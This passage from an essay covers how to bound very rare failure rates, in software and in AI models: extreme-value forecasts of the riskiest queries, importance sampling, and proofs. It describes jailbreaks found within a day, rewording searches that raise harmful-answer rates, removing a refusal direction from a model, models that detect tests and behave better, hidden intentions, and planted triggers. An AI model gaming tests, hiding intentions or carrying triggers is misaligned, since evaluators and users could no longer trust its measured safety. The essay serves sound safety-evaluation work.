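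They then asked where such prior confidence could come from. Finding and fixing faults makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures usually appear first. By its 40th failure, one command and control system had been tested for 22 times the average time to the next failure, and by its 130th, for 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

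A good record with earlier products adds surprisingly little confidence in a new one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor had no prior view of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give a 92% chance, while reaching 99.9% takes 998 successes, all on products similar enough to the new one to count as evidence. Combining a good record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either does alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the gain was not dramatic.

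Some products are extremely reliable. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But it is difficult to know before release that a product will be this reliable.

Later work has changed the details more than the conclusion. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so doubts about the simulator and the grader mattered more than the number of trials. They also wrote that the lowest failure rate that can be justified depends on the system and the evidence, and that their earlier paper had often been misread as ruling out any claim below about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear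 reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for a reactor 20 years earlier.

Strigini's work on self-driving cars shows how much prior evidence changes the amount of testing needed. It uses the conservative form of Bayesian inference that also underlies releasing a system in stages. If the developer is 90% confident before testing that a car meets a stricter goal than the one required, the developer needs only a quarter of the test miles RAND calculated, but at 10% confidence the number needed is higher than RAND's.

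### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

An ordinary test of a language model counts a harmless answer as a pass, even if the model had a one-in-1,000 chance of answering harmfully. Jones and colleagues instead measure that chance, which they call the elicitation probability, for each query. They then use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values in a much larger deployment.

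The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the fraction of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of this fraction against the score.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release. The score at that point is the forecast for the riskiest of those n queries.

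The line means that every tenfold increase in queries raises the top score by the same amount. If we write the highest probability as 10 to a negative power, the power shrinks by a constant factor each time. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The power has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast continues in the same way:

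| Number of queries | Top score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three patterns. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that gives a straight line here. Jones and colleagues support choosing this pattern partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

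A simulated deployment gives the forecast of aggregate risk. A probability is drawn for each of n queries, using the measured values for ordinary queries and the fitted line for the riskiest ones. The product formula for unequal episodes then combines these probabilities.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries seeking information about each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two versions of Claude and the base models behind them. They compared the method with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine the shape of the tail.

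When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings for the riskiest query, 72% were that close. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

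The average error was still large, at a factor of nearly 50, compared with about 235 for the baseline. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. For the aggregate risk over up to 500,000 queries, forecasts from 1,000 queries missed by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with more than 300 for the baseline.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, because a computer can calculate that in a single pass, but a model can give the same harmful information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would have more than an even chance of getting a harmful answer. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions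 about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the developer's instructions to the model varied. But the answer a model chooses from a list may be a poor guide to what it does when it acts freely.

### Estimating rare answers with fewer samples

Measuring elicitation probabilities by repetition takes many samples. A harmful answer that has a one-in-10,000 chance will usually not appear in 500 samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, and then correct for the alteration.

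For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the altered model gives it with probability 0.5. Each time the answer appears in the altered model's samples, it counts as 0.0002, the ratio of the two probabilities, instead of 1. It appears in half the samples, so the average is 0.0001, which is the original model's probability.

Angell and colleagues make the altered model by finding a direction in the original's internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, then partly removing it so that the model refuses less often. If the altered model differs too much from the original, the ratios vary so widely that the estimate becomes unreliable. They therefore blend the two models' probabilities for each next word, or have the altered model write only the beginning of an answer and the original write the rest. They choose the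 strength of the alteration, the blend and the switch point by trying different settings on a tenth of the queries.

They tested five open models on the 313 harmful requests described earlier, again using 10,000 ordinary samples per request as the reference. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for estimating how often models responded to harmless questions with flattery or invented facts, and its advantage was greater for rarer behaviours.

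By the 3/n rule, 10,000 samples without a harmful answer are consistent with a probability as high as three in 10,000. Angell and colleagues excluded requests whose samples contained no harmful answer from their comparison with the reference, so the comparison provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are for probabilities below about one in 10,000.

Importance sampling is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far too low. For example, the original model might also give a second harmful answer with probability 0.0001, while the altered model gives it only once in a million times. In 1,000 samples from the altered model, there is a 99.9% chance that this answer never appears, so the estimate leaves it out and the developer can't easily tell that it exists. In the rare case when it does appear, each appearance counts as 100, and the estimate is far too high.

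The method also requires access to the model's internals and uses another model to judge which answers are harmful. The experiments covered single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering. Rates are harder to measure for agents that take many steps, because the ratios multiply at every step and can vary much more.

Finding realistic examples of rare behaviour remains difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of training a model to generate such examples as the original model would. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which collects real examples by repeated sampling and trains the model on them. The baseline doesn't work for behaviour too rare to collect examples of.

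The Alignment Research Center, a research group, wants to avoid the need for examples. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes calculating how a network's internal activity varies from layer to layer, and using that to calculate the chance of a catastrophic output. In the paper's illustration, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each with a probability of one in 100, which gives 10⁻⁴⁰ if the features are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in 100. When the group described the idea, the method had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

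### From the test to the real deployment

Jones et al. and Angell et al. both checked their forecasts against further queries from the same source, not a real deployment. Angell et al. randomly split 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and probably contained rewordings of the same requests as the first.

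*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations like those it will have after release. Its developers acknowledge that such direct measurement has limited precision for very rare behaviour, as the 3/n rule implies. Realistic queries make the trials more relevant but do not reduce the number required.

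Even a very large test doesn't measure harm from uses it left out. Suppose three billion clean trials cover every existing use of a system, and a new use then grows to 1% of traffic. The limit on the rate of harm from the old uses is still one in a billion. But the test doesn't rule out harm in every episode of the new use, which would be 1% of all episodes. People also change their behaviour in response to a system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but a trial release can't include changes that come later.

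Attackers greatly widen the gap between testing and use, because they search for queries that work. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. The attackers that Jones and colleagues simulated did not learn from earlier attempts.

Even a simple search over rewordings can make a harmful answer much more likely. In the rewording experiment, Angell and colleagues compared the original wording of 100 harmful requests with the most dangerous of 25 rewordings of each, asking each version 100 times. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the rewording. An attacker who finds a query with a 1% chance of success needs only 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer, and can then share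 the query with others.

The method is also less reliable if a model detects tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model would misbehave in real use but detects 99.9% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only one trial in 1,000 then provides evidence about real use, so three billion clean trials support a limit of one in a million instead of one in a billion. If the model detects every test, the trials support no limit.

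The Alignment Research Center suggests that a model hiding its intentions would probably misjudge its situation occasionally, and so would be more likely than a harmless model to behave catastrophically during testing. A method that could estimate extremely small probabilities might then distinguish the two models even if testers never observed such a mistake. This would require much better estimates than anyone has yet demonstrated.

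The last assumption is that the fitted line stays straight. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking longer ones would have taken millions or billions of queries. A forecast from a test of 1,000 queries to the chat assistant's 3.65 trillion conversations would span nearly ten orders of magnitude.

A small error in the slope matters much more over such a distance. In the example above, the power shrinks by a factor of 1.5 with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the true factor is 1.3. At 100,000 queries, the forecast is 1.7% and the true value is 0.4%, so the forecast would still count as a success under the factor-of-ten standard. But it predicts that some query will reach a 10% chance of a harmful answer after about 2.6 million queries, when the true number is about 190 million. This error makes the model look more dangerous than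 it is, but an error in the other direction could make it look safer by just as much. In a related experiment, Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

Extrapolating from the highest scores can also fail completely. If one query in 10 million contains a hidden trigger that always causes harm, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.99% chance of missing every such query. In that case, the ten highest scores contain no information about them, yet a billion queries would include about 100. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that someone could deliberately plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect.

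These forecasts are most useful as an early warning. If a forecast predicts harm within the planned number of queries, the developer has good reason to fix the model before release, and can update the forecast with data from real use. A reassuring forecast extrapolated over ten orders of magnitude is much weaker evidence.

### What a proof can add

A proof can bound rates too small for any test to measure, because it covers every case its premises allow instead of a sample of them. For example, suppose an AI system controls a medicine pump through a small program that limits the dose. If engineers prove that the program never orders more than the limit, whatever the AI requests, they no longer need to know how often the AI requests a dose above the limit.

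They still need evidence that the limit is safe for the patient, that the pump delivers the dose the program sets, and that the program in the pump is the one they proved correct. Tests can help with the pump, but the 3/n rule applies to them too. If the pump fails to follow the program once in a million doses, the system can exceed the limit that often even though the proof is valid.

The gain is greatest when a proof replaces one extremely rare event with several more common ones. Suppose that harm requires three safeguards to fail, each at most once in 1,000 times. If they fail independently, the combined rate is one in a billion. The developer can support each rate with 3,000 clean trials, a total of 9,000 instead of three billion. (Each limit has 95% confidence, so by the union bound all three hold together with at least 85%.)

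This reduction in testing depends entirely on the safeguards failing independently. As with redundant programs, confirming independence by experiment could take as many trials as testing the whole system. If the first two safeguards fail together only once in a million trials, finding 3,000 such cases on which to test the third takes about three billion trials. A proof can establish independence in a mathematical model, but the real system may differ from the model.

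Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide strong enough assurance for advanced AI, partly because the conditions of use will change. They conclude that developers need guarantees based on a world model. This is a good argument for seeking proofs, but changing conditions can also make a world model wrong. A conservative model that allows for many possible changes is less likely to become wrong, though its builders must still decide which changes to include.

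In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to greatly reduce errors in proofs, but saw no such remedy for a mismatch between the formal description and the real world. Bridge builders can allow for what their models leave out by making a bridge stronger than the calculations require, but software often has no equivalent safety margin. If a proof turns out to be wrong, the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high.

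People could measure how often proofs turn out to be wrong, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties were in fact false. Such records would be direct evidence about q, the chance that a guarantee is flawed. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that q is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 comparable guarantees, all of which had turned out to be right.
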